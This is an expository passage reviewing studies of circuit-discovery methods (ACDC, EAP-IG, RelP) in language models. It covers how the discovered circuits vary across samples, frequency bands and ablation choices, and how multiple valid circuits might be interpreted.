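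Subnetwork Probing originally set ablated activations to zero, and Conmy and colleagues replaced the zeros with corrupted activations. As a control, they ran the method on "reset" networks, which lacked the trained behaviour. It could still find subgraphs that scored well in these networks when it used zeros, and to some extent when it used corrupted activations. They took this as a sign that the method was somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

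### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues tested how much ACDC's circuits vary when the task stays the same. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The corrupted prompts had random words in place of the repeated ones. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common, or from a control mixture of all four. They extracted 75 circuits, using three fresh samples for each combination of the five conditions and five models.

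Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, the average was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Frequency affected the selection, but even two samples from the same band gave very different circuits. Only 21% to 27% of that model's circuit edges recurred in all three samples from a band. However, when a circuit from one sample was tested on another, it was on average 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on its own sample, depending on the model.

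To test transfer between bands, Makou and colleagues started with a strict core, the edges selected in all five conditions, and added edges from one band's circuit. This raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and 73.3 points on the others, and in Pythia-70M by 12.2 and 9.9 points. They call the added edges band-specific, meaning that they appeared in only one condition. But in every model the increase equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and elsewhere they report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, including edges that other bands shared. If so, it shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, but not that the edges unique to a band do.

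The strict core was also a poor circuit by itself. It kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions did far better, closing at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models.

Equivalent routes would produce this pattern. If some searches keep route A and others keep route B, the strict core contains neither, although every individual circuit works. If five searches each keep one of two interchangeable edges, at least three must keep the same one, so the majority core always includes one of them. With three or more alternatives, the majority core could also contain none of them.

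The variation occurs beyond ACDC and copying. EAP-IG selected largely different edges, but its circuits also did at most 4.6 points better on their own band. On subject–verb agreement, 75 further circuits again had different edges but transferred broadly, and repeating the search changed the selected edges in all five models.

### A control with two real mechanisms

Broad transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect a difference, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

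Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers ran ACDC only on these six.

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different samples | 0.789 | accuracy ratio 0.999 |
| Different rules | 0.211 | efficiency −0.056 |

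Transfer efficiency is the average benefit of the added edges on other conditions divided by their benefit on their own condition. It was about zero between the two rules but 0.81 to 0.97 between frequency bands, so the tests can detect a model that uses different mechanisms on different inputs. The control did not include a case where two components with equivalent content are active on the same input.

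### The choice of ablation in the transfer test

In the frequency experiment, each circuit had a small advantage on its own band. The table shows how many percentage points more the added edges raised accuracy on that band than on other bands.

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
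| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation (p at most 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p at least 0.093). Under zero ablation it nearly disappeared, and it reversed slightly in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from resampling and not from real specialisation.

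The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the three larger models, the advantage was two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling, but it varied too much between circuits to be statistically significant. Zero ablation reduced those models' circuits to less than 0.4% accuracy, which left hardly any performance to compare. Makou and colleagues themselves warn, in their agreement experiment, that a result that is significant under one ablation but not another doesn't show that the two ablations disagree.

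Mean ablation also reduced the strict core's accuracy, to between 28% and 32% in the two smaller models and to at most 0.5% in the three larger ones. This is probably partly because the corrupted prompts differ from the clean prompts only at the five repeated words. A resampled edge therefore still carries intact information about the first occurrence of those words and about the target, while averaging over many prompts erases most of that information. The core may have relied on edges that the search had treated as removed.

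### How keeping a component's other edges hides the choice

The looser faithfulness test, which keeps all outgoing edges of a circuit's components, also hides which of two equivalent routes the search selected.

Suppose A and B both feed two later components, P and Q. One search keeps A → P and B → Q, and another keeps B → P and A → Q. Each circuit contains one edge from A and one from B, so the looser evaluation restores all four edges in both cases. The two circuits would get the same score even though they share no edges, because the evaluation tests the same network twice.

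The looser evaluation also adds back edges that an incomplete core is missing. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core was right on 12.4% of prompts when Makou and colleagues kept only its selected edges, and on 97.4% when they kept all the outgoing edges of its components. Someone who saw only the higher figure would conclude that the searches had converged on one nearly complete circuit.

### Consistency, necessity and specificity

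Li and Subramani examined variation between individual inputs instead of between samples. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they built a circuit from the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this for six tasks, including addition and IOI, in five models with two to four billion parameters.

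They define three properties:

- Consistency is the share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost from ablating the task circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.
- Specificity is the accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

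They scored the units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), a similar method with different rules for computing the gradient.

| Units and search method | Median consistency | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity in points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
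| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were inconsistent but specific. The results for necessity and specificity held when mean ablation replaced zero ablation. The largest differences were in two Llama models, where the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. Consistency doesn't depend on the type of ablation, because it is measured by comparing the circuits before any ablation.

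This robustness applies to the damage from ablating circuits the search had already chosen. Li and Subramani did not repeat the search with a different replacement, and both searches used the same corrupted prompts. With different corrupted prompts, the searches could therefore have selected other units, even though zero and mean ablation gave similar results for the units tested.

Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

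### Two readings of many valid circuits

In small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of searching for one. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this for small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. They found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. In a separate 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary greatly between inputs in larger models, where nobody can check every circuit.

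When there are two valid circuits, the model may use both routes at once, or it may use only one, which the method cannot identify. These cases can be hard to distinguish. In the worked example, if the search replaces whole components, mean ablation gives the same two circuits whether the later component reads both A and B or reads B only when A is missing.

Repeated searches of the same model find different circuits, which mostly supports the view that the method is responsible for the variation. Makou and colleagues also ranked edges by EAP-IG score and kept the same number. This selection excluded 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one band, while the core edges ranked well inside it. Many of the edges that vary may therefore be marginal ones that a slight change in the data pushes across the threshold, rather than parts of complete alternative routes.

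Direct contributions in the intact model are better evidence that it uses several routes. In GPT-2 small, all three name movers copy the right name to the output before any ablation. Makou and colleagues also cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the prompt.

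Their own circuits give some evidence against complete duplicates. Removing a circuit's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. If a model had a second, separate route, that route should have kept working, as A does when we mean-ablate B. The alternatives more likely share essential edges and differ in the paths between them. Resampling could still have disrupted an intact second route by sending it conflicting signals, so the result doesn't rule one out.

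The route may also differ from input to input. Li and Subramani ablated the sparse-autoencoder features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features instead greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. They infer that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. If so, a single circuit for the whole task would leave out the features that select the name.

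Makou and colleagues think their evidence directly supports the claims that the searches are unstable and that several circuits are interchangeable, but is only compatible with the model having several independent pathways. They suggest testing for such pathways with targeted ablations of several discovered circuits. If the model could still do the task after losing either of two circuits, but not after losing both, it would have two sufficient routes. A backup that is inactive until the main route is ablated would give the same result, so the researcher would also have to measure what each route contributes before the ablation.
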